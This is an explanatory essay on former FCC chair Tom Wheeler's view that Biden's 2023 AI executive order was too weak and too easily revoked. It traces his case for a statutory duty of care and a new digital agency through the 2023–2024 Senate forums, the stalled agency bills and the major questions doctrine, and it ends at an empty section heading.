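# Tom Wheeler on Biden's AI Executive Order and Congress's Failure to Legislate

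## Tom Wheeler and the 2023 executive order on AI

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman and author who from 2013 to 2017 chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting, telephone and internet networks. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the 2023 order"), a long set of instructions to federal agencies on artificial intelligence. Wheeler welcomed it but argued that only Congress could give AI lasting oversight, by passing a law and creating a permanent expert agency. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when he returned to the presidency.

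Wheeler had worked on both sides of regulation. Before joining the FCC, he ran the trade associations for the cable television industry (NCTA) and the wireless industry (CTIA), and he started or helped start several companies selling cable, wireless and video services. As chairman, he led the FCC in adopting net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike), consumer privacy protections and stronger cybersecurity, according to his Brookings profile, *Tom Wheeler*. He is a visiting fellow at Brookings, a Washington think tank, and a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. He is also the only person in both the Cable Television Hall of Fame and the Wireless Hall of Fame, which makes it hard to cast him as an enemy of the industries he regulated. He published *Techlash: Who Makes the Rules in the Digital Gilded Age?* in the same year as the order, and he brought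 much the same question to AI.

### Orders, statutes, agencies and promises

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a primer for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power the president already holds under Article II of the Constitution or that Congress has delegated. So an order can direct agencies and their staff fairly freely, but it can apply to a private company only where existing law gives the president power over that company. A court can strike down an order that the president lacked the power to issue, Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on delegated power, and a later president can revoke an order.

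Presidents routinely revoke their predecessors' executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a labor rule. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, all within weeks of taking office. An order lasts only if each new president chooses to leave it in place, as every president since Harry Truman has done with his 1948 order desegregating the armed forces.

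A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over the president's veto. It can bind anyone under US jurisdiction, including private companies, and only another statute or a court ruling can remove it. A new president who wants to repeal a statute therefore needs the votes of both chambers, a requirement that also makes statutes hard to pass.

Congress can also pass a statute creating a standing agency, a permanent regulator with its own staff and the power to make and enforce rules for the businesses it oversees. Examples are the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which dates from 1914 and polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Courts can overturn an agency's rules, but Congress can abolish the agency only by passing a new statute.

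A president cannot repeal the law that created the FTC but can control the agency by replacing its commissioners, which has become easier since 2023. At the time of the order, a 1935 Supreme Court precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, still barred presidents from firing FTC commissioners without cause. The Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The law firm Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) reports the Court's holding that statutory limits on removing the commissioners violate the separation of powers. The case arose from Trump's firing of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter in March 2025. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes the ruling as a major expansion of presidential control.

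Voluntary commitments are by far the weakest of the four tools. They are safety promises that companies make to the government without a law requiring them, so they apply only to companies that sign, and those companies can later withdraw.

### Washington in October 2023

When Biden signed the order, the United States had no general statute governing the companies that develop AI. Congress had legislated on the government's own use of the technology, in the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act, and older laws against fraud and discrimination also applied to AI. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings described what the executive branch had added by then in testimony to a House subcommittee. *How the White House Executive Order on AI* (Turner Lee, 2024) starts with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the White House published in October 2022. The National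 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, followed in January 2023 with a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Turner Lee also counted at least a dozen agencies that had issued some sort of binding guidance on automated systems in the industries they oversee.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full. The most substantial was a promise to "red-team" systems before every major public release, which means having people, including outside experts, attack a system to find its flaws. The testers would examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. The companies also promised to share information about risks with one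 another and with governments, protect their unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot safely do. The last two promises, to prioritize research on societal risks and to develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, are too vague for anyone to tell when a company has broken them.

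Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not apply to existing products such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September. In its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House promised an executive order and continued work on bipartisan legislation.

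Biden issued the order seven weeks later, but Congress did not pass the legislation. In *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, three analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, write that Biden relied on executive powers because Congress could not agree on a law.

### What the order did

The order's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects from nuclear weapons to visa processing. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The actions varied widely in legal force.

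In section 4.2, the order's strongest provision, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president impose binding requirements on companies for national defense. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which developers build many applications. The order counted one as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its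 developer put safeguards on the version it sold.

A company developing such a model, or showing that it intended to, had to keep the government informed about its current and planned training runs and the security around them. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it protected them, the results of red-team tests, and what it had done to fix the problems those tests revealed.

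The order used computing power to decide which models counted, at least until Commerce set better criteria. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real clusters run well below their maximum and would take longer. The model threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. Harris and Jaikaran noted that it exceeded most models in use, and cited researchers' estimates that no model to date had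 reached it, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it.

Section 4.2 required companies to give the government information, but it gave officials no power to block a training run or stop a release. Until NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any relevant tests it had run, which was not quite a requirement to run them. This was still a real change from July, when the companies had only promised to test and publish. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, a collection of comments by the think tank's scholars, Mark MacCarthy reported an administration official's warning that the Justice Department would go to court to enforce the requirement if necessary.

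John Villasenor, in the same collection, thought the provision was a mistake. Congress had written the Defense Production Act to help the government obtain goods and services for national security, and he objected to Biden's using it to build "a comprehensive new regulatory framework" for AI developers. He also worried that foreign spies could steal a government list of who holds the most powerful models, where the big computing clusters are and how their owners protect them. A reporting law would carry the same risk of theft, but the legal objection applies only to the order. No AI statute supported the reporting requirement, so it would have been struck down if a court had read the Defense Production Act as narrowly as Villasenor did.

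Section 4.2 also used the president's emergency economic powers to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules for US cloud computing providers. The rules would require providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large AI models with potential for malicious hacking. Providers would have to comply only if Commerce issued a final rule.

Biden needed much less help from Congress for the order's instructions to federal agencies, because he was directing his own administration. Section 10.1 gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. Under that guidance, each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever its use of AI affected people's rights or safety. These practices included, where appropriate, telling people that a system was in use, checking it for discrimination,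 and letting a human reconsider decisions that went against them. OMB issued its memorandum on March 28, 2024, the last day the order allowed.

The order also reached companies and laboratories outside government, but only those that took federal money. OMB had to develop a way to make agencies' AI contracts comply with the guidance, so companies that wanted federal business would have to meet federal terms. Agencies that fund life-sciences research were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework, which was meant to keep dangerous sequences from people who might misuse them.

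Much of the rest of the order asked agencies to write non-binding guidance. The Secretary of Labor, for instance, had 180 days to publish principles and best practices for employers that "could be used to mitigate" AI's harms to workers, covering job losses, pay, safety and the monitoring of staff. Employers did not have to follow them. NIST's guidelines for developing safe AI were also voluntary, with the stated aim of promoting "consensus industry standards". MacCarthy pointed out that the standards for watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, would apply only to government agencies, and that private companies could choose whether to adopt them.

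For critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, the order set out a process for turning advice into rules. The Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate NIST's risk framework into its safety guidelines. White House officials were then to coordinate steps to make appropriate parts of those guidelines mandatory, which would have required further action by agencies with the legal authority to regulate those industries. The CSIS analysts called the order "a kind of workplan as much as a rule" because it left work like this to be completed later.

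Two clauses near the end of the order limited even its mandatory parts. One required agencies to carry out the order within existing law and with money Congress had appropriated. Under the other, the order created no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. Someone treated unfairly by an agency's AI system could still sue under other laws, but not on the ground that the agency had violated the order.

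The order also did not bind independent regulators. Its definition of "agency" excluded them, and Biden instead "encouraged" them to act "as they deem appropriate". He encouraged the FTC to act on competition and consumer protection, and the FCC, Wheeler's former agency, to consider measures including new rules against AI-assisted robocalls.

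## Autumn 2023: why Wheeler said the order was not enough

Wheeler's comment on the order appeared in the same Brookings collection as MacCarthy's and Villasenor's. He compared AI to the Hydra, the many-headed monster of Greek myth, and called the order an "awe-inspiring" attempt to swing at every head. On November 2, three days after the signing, he discussed the order in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *A First Step Toward AI Regulation with Tom Wheeler* (2023). He also discussed his argument with Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor, in a podcast interview for CAFE.

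Much of what Wheeler said about the order was praise. He told Bharara that the speed and completeness of the work would make your head spin, and that the order balanced oversight and innovation very well. In the Brookings comment he welcomed it as a sharp break from decades in which Washington had left digital companies alone. He said Biden's team had moved "as far and as hard as possible within existing authority". He thought the order fell short because of the limits of presidential power, which redrafting could not change.

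Wheeler said in consecutive sentences that AI needed oversight so vast that it exceeded the president's powers, and that the next president could cancel the order "with the stroke of a pen". His remedy for both problems was a statute, but the two objections need different evidence. In October 2023, anyone could begin to judge whether the order was too weak by comparing what it compelled people to do with the harms it was meant to prevent. Nobody disputed that a later president could revoke it. The practical questions were whether one would and how much would disappear with it, and the answers depended on an election a year away. A statute might also fix one fault and leave the other, since Congress could pass a weak law that lasts for decades.

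### Too weak

Wheeler thought the reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act was the order's most consequential provision. He also credited the instructions to federal agencies on AI officers, purchasing and funding, and the call for regulators to use their existing powers against fraud and discrimination. Beyond these, he wrote, "the president's mandatory authority runs dry", and agencies could only offer guidance and standards that no company had to follow. He told Bharara that much of the order was "hortatory", meaning that it urged people to act without compelling them. Wheeler said that after releasing the order, Biden told a group of senators that he knew the limits of his authority and that they needed to pass legislation.

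Wheeler's list of binding provisions left out the planned rules for cloud providers and critical infrastructure, but agencies had not yet written those rules, so the omission barely weakens his argument.

Other contributors to the Brookings collection named specific gaps. Turner Lee asked how anyone would identify a civil rights violation inside an opaque AI system, and what recourse the injured person would have. She wrote that Congress would have to guide the agencies on both questions. Darrell West noted that, without legislation, the order could not deal with fake videos from outside the government, with a presidential election a year away. Wheeler mentioned privacy and copyright. He told Bharara that companies had trained their models on people's writing and personal information without permission and turned both into corporate assets.

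MacCarthy agreed that the order was weak. Outside national security, he found "pretty slim pickings" in new requirements on companies, and he faulted the administration for not asking Congress for any new powers beyond a privacy law to protect children.

Like Villasenor, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act. He told a House subcommittee so in 2024 and cited a letter in which twenty state attorneys general made the same objection to the Commerce Department. If the critics were right, the president had even less power to impose requirements than Wheeler supposed, because the provision Wheeler valued most had no sound legal basis. Their objection undercuts his praise for the order but supports his conclusion that it was not enough, since only Congress could have settled the matter by granting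 the power outright.

Wheeler's other example of the order's weakness was AI models that anyone can download and modify. Meta had released one, and people could adapt such models for good or bad on a "beefy laptop", a phrase he took from a leaked Google email. These models were less capable than the best from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and they fell below the order's computing threshold. He asked Bharara how anyone would get to "two guys and a dog in a garage in Estonia". He fairly described what the order could not reach, but this is a poor argument for a statute, since an act of Congress would also have trouble reaching such developers. Congress could put duties on Meta before it releases a model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

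### Too easily reversed

Thierer agreed with Wheeler, almost word for word, that the order was fragile. In a note to his testimony he wrote that a different president could change it "with the stroke of a pen", and that this was all the more reason for Congress to establish a more stable framework. He disliked the order and Wheeler admired it, so the point evidently does not depend on one's opinion of its contents.

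Wheeler thought a revocable policy would do harm even before anyone revoked it. He expected governments to develop international norms for AI, and he told Bharara that Europe and China were both significantly ahead of the United States in making their own rules. To take part successfully, he said, a government had to know its own position, and it could not do so with a policy that a new administration might overturn. He had similarly argued in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, in June 2023, that the first government to regulate defines the discussion for all the others, as the European Union had done for privacy with its General Data Protection Regulation.

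The events of that week only partly supported Wheeler's argument. Andrew Wyckoff, another contributor to the Brookings collection, noted that G7 leaders issued a statement on the day of the signing, with a code of conduct for AI developers that mirrored many elements of the order. The administration had negotiated this without a statute behind it. But the code was voluntary, so governments risked little by agreeing to it with a partner that might change its mind. Wheeler's argument is stronger for binding agreements, where other countries would have to change their own laws in return.

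Thierer doubted that Europe was an example to follow. He told the subcommittee that Europe had chosen heavy regulation and that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American. The count does not show that regulation made the difference. It also does not rebut Wheeler's point about who writes the rules, because those American companies have to follow European privacy law when they serve Europeans.

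### A duty of care and a new agency

Bharara asked Wheeler for the one or two most important things Congress should do. Wheeler named a duty of care and an agency with expertise in AI.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to foresee the harm one's product may do and to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Wheeler, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman, all former officials, had already proposed one for the big online platforms in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* (2020). They traced the duty to the common law, which judges have built up case by case since the Middle Ages, and illustrated it with *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, a 1916 case about a car with a faulty wooden wheel. Another company had made the wheel, but Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Buick was responsible for making the car carefully wherever it could foresee danger. An AI developer under the same duty would have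 to consider what its model might do when other people use it and address the foreseeable dangers in advance. Courts usually apply the duty after an injury, but Wheeler wanted it in a statute, with a regulator to enforce it beforehand.

The 2020 paper proposed a Digital Platform Agency for that job. Three commissioners would run it for staggered five-year terms, with no more than two from the same party. A Code Council of industry and public experts would draft codes of conduct for the agency to approve and enforce, and the agency could act alone if the drafts were not good enough. In *Regulating Digital Industries*, a 2023 Brookings webinar on his book of that name, MacCarthy traced the idea to the 1980s breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T, which all three authors had lived through. A federal judge supervised the breakup for 12 years, with help from state and federal regulators. MacCarthy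 concluded that competition in a network industry needs continuing supervision.

Axios' *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* reported in 2020 that the next Congress was likely to take up the idea only if Democrats won both chambers and the presidency. Democrats won all three, but Congress did not create the agency.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wheeler extended the proposal to AI in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. The agency would identify and measure a risk, have a code of behavior written to reduce it, and penalize companies that broke the code. In his June article, he explained how the code would be written. The agency would set a deadline and publish a report on the problem with possible remedies. A group from industry, civil society and government would then write the code, and the agency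 would approve or edit it line by line before enforcing it. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own body, already regulates brokers in a similar way under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Wheeler thought that how the agency worked mattered as much as whether it existed. He argued that industrial-era regulators had copied the top-down management of the companies they oversaw and issued detailed rules. He wanted the new agency to copy software companies instead, working in the open, revising its rules quickly and concentrating on the greatest risks. It would regulate AI in a video game much more lightly than AI that could endanger a power grid. Its rules would specify results and let companies choose how to achieve them.

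Wheeler told Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, that he had tried this three times at the FCC. Executives who had complained that regulation was too rigid then complained of "regulatory uncertainty", and he concluded that they wanted no regulation at all. He may have been right, but a company can also sincerely want to know in advance what the law requires, and constantly revised codes make that harder. Such codes also limit the permanence Wheeler hoped to get from Congress, because a statute would fix the duty of care and the agency's existence, but the agency's commissioners could change the codes as often as they liked.

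### Licenses

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a new agency too, one that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. Wheeler liked the idea of an agency but opposed licensing. He told Bharara that such proposals "end up benefiting the big companies themselves". A newcomer that needs a license has to win over a regulator before it can compete for customers, and the largest companies have the most influence with regulators. In June he had compared getting a license to building a moat around your castle and pulling up the drawbridge.

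Wheeler based his case against licensing AI on the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalled that broadcast licenses were once supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. At the industry's urging, the government had weakened or dropped those expectations until the licenses mainly protected the businesses that held them. He also argued that licensing could not deal with downloadable models. During his chairmanship, the FCC shut down a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter, and he expected "pirate AI" to be just as possible. He wanted standards for results that would apply to everyone, licensed or not.

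In the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing an FDA for Algorithms*, published in June 2023, Thierer and Neil Chilson made the broader charge that regulators of a single industry run the highest risk of capture, which means serving the companies they oversee instead of the public. Wheeler's own story supports them, because the FCC is an expert standing agency much like the one he wanted for AI, and by his account its licensees outmaneuvered it. When Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised the problem of capture in their 2024 conversation, Wheeler replied that rules about results would leave companies free to innovate. That offers small firms some reassurance, but it does not explain how the agency would resist large ones, whose experts would help write its codes.

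### One agency or many

MacCarthy objected to the AI agency itself. He wrote in the Brookings collection that the order "properly avoids" creating one, because the benefits and risks of AI appear only when people use a model for a particular purpose. MacCarthy (2023) had set out the alternative a few weeks earlier in *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. If a bank uses AI to assess borrowers, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can enforce the fair lending laws, and if an employer uses it to choose staff, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can enforce the laws against discrimination. He wanted Congress to give such agencies new powers along lines proposed by his colleague Alex Engler, such as the power to inspect a model and its training data or to require a system to be accurate for protected groups as well as overall.

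MacCarthy supported a new regulator for search, social media, online shopping, app stores and advertising technology. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) proposed letting it police AI within those businesses but not oversee general-purpose models. At the Brookings webinar, MacCarthy warned that an agency for everything digital would lack focus.

Wheeler replied in his April article that separate agencies acting in their own sectors do not amount to a national policy. He later conceded to Frazier and colleagues that road safety and medical device regulators probably had the powers they needed. The new agency would handle the broader problems and lend its experts to the other agencies.

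Each of them is more convincing about some cases than others. The employment regulator can deal with a biased hiring tool, and adding a second regulator would help little. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen belongs to no sector until someone uses it, and by then it is too late. MacCarthy has since changed his position on such models. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) proposed requiring a government license for every frontier model, the most advanced kind of general-purpose system. Independent auditors would first check each model for cybersecurity risks, biological risks and loss of human control. Their licensing plan is closer to Altman's than to Wheeler's. But they also wanted Congress to set the policy in place of "ad hoc" decisions by the executive branch, which was Wheeler's main point in 2023.

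Thierer wanted Congress to act to protect innovation. His framework would build on existing agencies, override state and local AI laws that conflicted with one another, and let developers experiment without asking permission. He and Wheeler used similar language, both calling for flexible, risk-based standards that industry, government and outside groups would work out together. But Wheeler's agency would penalize a company that ignored the standards, while Thierer would rely mainly on existing agencies and the courts, which could act if the company broke an existing law.

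## 2023 and 2024: the Senate forums, the stalled bills and the courts

Senate leaders had been working toward an AI law for four months when Biden signed the order. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, announced his SAFE Innovation framework. Ambrose (2023) explained that the letters stood for security, accountability, democratic foundations and explainability, the last meaning that an AI system should be able to show how it reached a conclusion. Schumer chose Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Todd Young and Mike Rounds, both Republicans, to help him. The framework listed aims but contained no legal text, and Axios (2023) reported that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation.

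In his speech launching the framework, Schumer said that committee hearings alone would not be enough, because AI moved so quickly and Congress had so little history of legislating on it. He promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" at which experts would advise senators directly.

### Nine closed meetings

The four senators held nine forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023. More than 150 experts discussed subjects including jobs, elections, copyright, national security and "doomsday scenarios". The senators moderated while their guests argued with one another.

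More than 65 senators attended the first forum, according to Tech Policy Press's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). The guests included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, but some wanted a new AI agency while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as NIST. Schumer told reporters afterward that "no consensus emerged yet" on licensing and testing, Roll Call (2023) reported.

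The organizers kept out the public and the press, and senators at the first forum could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who attended, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. Critics also objected to the guest lists. Miller estimated that about 60 percent of the guests at the first forum came from prominent technology companies. Of the 127 people who attended the first seven forums, 13 came from labor unions. At the ninth forum, on national security, two of the 21 guests represented civil society groups and one represented a union.

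Many participants still found the meetings useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator, had expected a "nothingburger" and said she learned a lot. Young said he had expected more disagreement about the government's role. Lazzaro (2023) judged the discussions favorably in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, published in Fortune's newsletter. The senators later published links to the participants' written statements. This partly answers the complaint about secrecy, but outsiders still could not tell which arguments had persuaded anyone.

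Two days after Biden signed the executive order, the senators held a forum on AI in areas such as banking, hiring and health care. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, had worried that the order would affect the discussion, but she told Miller that it did not. She found most of the order too high-level, while people at the forum made more concrete proposals.

### The roadmap of May 2024

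In May 2024 the four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page "roadmap". Their firmest proposal was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, a figure they took from an earlier national commission. They also supported a comprehensive privacy law and a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data.

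On regulation, the senators mostly asked Senate committees to consider, explore or review questions such as when the government should require companies to test a model before release, and whether the law needed new standards of liability for AI developers. In the meantime, they encouraged companies not to release systems that could not meet industry standards. They came close to Wheeler's duty of care in suggesting a law to ensure that companies take reasonable steps to consider risks to children when designing products. They also asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and make sure that existing regulators could get the information they needed, but did not propose a new regulator. This was much nearer to MacCarthy's approach than to Wheeler's.

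Wheeler appears to have said almost nothing in public about the forums, but he did comment on the roadmap. He told Frazier and colleagues that the senators deserved a "hooray" for producing something bipartisan and for the $32 billion. But he said people feared losing control both of the algorithms and of how humans use them, and he thought the senators had concentrated on the algorithms. This is not quite fair, because the senators devoted whole sections to work, elections, privacy and uses of AI in housing, finance and medicine, although those sections lacked binding proposals.

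Schumer said AI was hard to regulate because it changed so fast. Wheeler had a better reply, agreeing and saying this was the reason to build an agency that could adapt. Schumer had used AI's speed to justify a new way of gathering advice, but after the forums ended, the same committees still had to write the same kind of bills.

### Two bills for a new agency

Senators had already introduced two bills to create a regulator like the one Wheeler wanted. Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont, both Democrats, introduced one of them on May 18, 2023, two days after Altman asked the Senate for an AI agency. It updated a bill Bennet had first proposed in 2022 and dealt more explicitly with AI. Also on May 18, Mitchell (2023) reported in *Wheeler presses for new oversight structure on AI* that Wheeler thought momentum was building in Congress for such an agency.

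A bill summary from Senator Bennet's office, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), describes a five-member commission that could investigate companies, make rules and impose fines. It could also designate some platforms as "systemically important" and make them submit their algorithms to audits. A Code Council would propose standards, as in the 2020 plan by Wheeler and his co-authors. Bennet publicly called Wheeler the father of the idea. After five years, an independent panel would recommend whether to extend the commission, according to The Lobby News (2023).

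Warren introduced the other bill on July 27, 2023, with Lindsey Graham, a Republican. It was 158 pages long and went further. *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from Warren's office, describes a commission that would enforce the law alongside the FTC and the Justice Department. The bill would ban dominant platforms from favoring their own products, let the government review their past and future mergers, and place a duty of care on companies that process personal data. Dominant platforms would also need a license, which they could lose for repeated violations.

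Wheeler opposed licensing AI but generally supported the direction of both bills. The positions are compatible, since he objected to AI licenses mainly because they would keep out newcomers, and Warren and Graham wanted to license only companies that already dominated their markets. But their focus on platforms made the bill an awkward fit for AI. They named Facebook, Google and Amazon as targets, and a company like OpenAI, which sold access to models, did not obviously belong on the list.

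The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, warned that powerful politicians could use the Warren–Graham commission for their own ends (CCIA, 2023). The industry had an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning is serious for anyone who wants an agency because it will outlast a president. The warning is stronger now that the Supreme Court has let presidents fire FTC commissioners at will.

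In January 2024, after the forums, all four sponsors wrote to Schumer asking for a new agency. Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) compared the moment to 1934, when Congress created the FCC, and 1958, when it created the Federal Aviation Administration. They argued that separate laws on privacy, competition and safety would leave gaps for companies to exploit, and that it would be a mistake to "fixate on AI" while ignoring the rest of the industry. Four months later, Schumer's group left the agency out of its roadmap.

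Neither bill reached a committee vote. The Senate referred each to committee on the day it was introduced. The Bennet–Welch bill went to the Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records that it died there with no further action. The Warren–Graham bill, which unlike the other had a Republican sponsor, got no further. It went to the Judiciary Committee, and CongressDocket's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) shows no later action. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

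### Why Congress stalls

On October 31, 2023, the day after Biden signed the order, Bennet and Welch joined Wheeler at *Techlash* (2023), a Brookings event for his book. All three praised the order, but Bennet said that the country could not regulate AI one administration at a time, just as it could not regulate banks or deal with climate change that way.

The moderator, Cecilia Kang of The New York Times, said she had seen more than a dozen privacy bills come to nothing and found it hard not to be cynical. Welch had started a House privacy group with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, in 2013, and ten years later there was still no general privacy law. He said members each wrote "one-off" bills about whatever concerned them most, then got stuck arguing about the effects on competition, while companies used their influence and some colleagues opposed regulation altogether. Bennet thought that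 even if Congress passed a privacy law, it would never get to the other problems. Both concluded that Congress should create an agency once and let it handle the details.

Michael Nelson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who was in the audience, put the chances of a comprehensive digital agency at one in a thousand. He had worked on telecommunications law in the Clinton White House. He said his team wrote a slim bill in 1994, then watched for two years as each part of the industry inserted language to hold back the others. The result was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a "monster bill" that took seven years of lawsuits to sort out. He asked how the senators would get past people who liked the current system.

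Welch and Bennet had no real answer to Nelson's problem. Welch called it an existential challenge for democracy and blamed *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let companies and unions spend without limit on elections. Bennet said that donors often did not have to spend the money, because threatening to fund an opponent was enough to stop a politician from acting. He pointed out that Congress had nevertheless passed a major climate law in 2022, though only with Democratic votes and after one hesitant senator changed his mind.

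The senators give good reasons why an agency would be useful, but those reasons also largely explain why Congress had not created one. If Congress is too slow and too exposed to lobbying to pass a privacy law, it will also struggle to create an agency with power over privacy, competition and AI, which every affected company would have a reason to fight.

### The major questions doctrine

Even if Congress had passed one of the bills, the new agency would still have been subject to court review. Eight weeks before the order, Wheeler and a fellow FCC veteran published *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (Brookings, 2023). It examined the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance.

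The Court set out this "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The Environmental Protection Agency had tried to make the power industry shift to cleaner electricity generation, relying on a law that told it to identify the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that such general words did not clearly authorize so large a change. Wheeler and his co-author expected companies to make the same argument against almost anything important that an AI agency did. The justices had not defined a major question precisely, so nobody would know for years which rules would survive. The authors feared that investors might meanwhile hold back money from AI companies willing to meet higher standards.

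They compared the doctrine to a shark waiting to obstruct any action by Congress or the agencies. The comparison overstates the obstacle to Congress, which can satisfy the doctrine by stating clearly what an agency may do. Their stronger point was that clear statutes are hard to pass. Both had taken part in negotiating the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which Justice Antonin Scalia called a "model of ambiguity". They agreed, and said the ambiguity had been essential to winning the votes.

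Suppose Congress tells an agency to make sure that AI serves the public interest. Members who disagree about what this means can all vote for the bill, but a court may later decide that the words do not clearly allow the agency to require safety tests before a model's release. If the bill spells out the testing requirement, the agency has a much stronger case in court, but members who dislike testing will vote against it. The problem is worst for the kind of agency Wheeler wanted, which would write new codes for dangers that Congress had not foreseen and so could not spell out in a bill. The law review article *Emerging Technology Governance in the Shadow of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Monast, 2023) found the same conflict between the major questions doctrine and the flexible powers that governing AI requires.

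Wheeler and his co-author considered several ways AI rules might survive the doctrine. They suggested, "with heavy irony", that the Court might spare rules with support from both parties, since it had so far used the doctrine only against Biden's policies. Congress could write explicit legislation, but they thought passing it might be nearly impossible. The best outcome, in their view, would be for the Court itself to limit or reverse the doctrine, though neither Congress nor the president could make it do so.

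They thought people underrated government purchasing as a remedy. Federal, state and local governments could announce that they would buy AI only from companies that kept the White House's voluntary commitments. Governments would be the dominant buyers in defense, health care and education, so investors would have a reason to favor companies that kept the commitments. The big public and private buyers could also set up a ratings agency to compare AI products on performance and safety. The authors thought the Court would have difficulty interfering with any of this.

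Purchasing is a sensible way around the courts, but federal purchasing is largely an executive tool. Biden used it in the 2023 order, and a later president can change such terms as easily as the rest of an order. Unless Congress writes the purchasing rules into law, they have the weakness that Wheeler wanted a statute to fix. State and local buyers would not have to follow a new president, so their part of the plan is more durable. Neither kind of buyer has much influence over a company that does not want public contracts.

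### After *Loper Bright*

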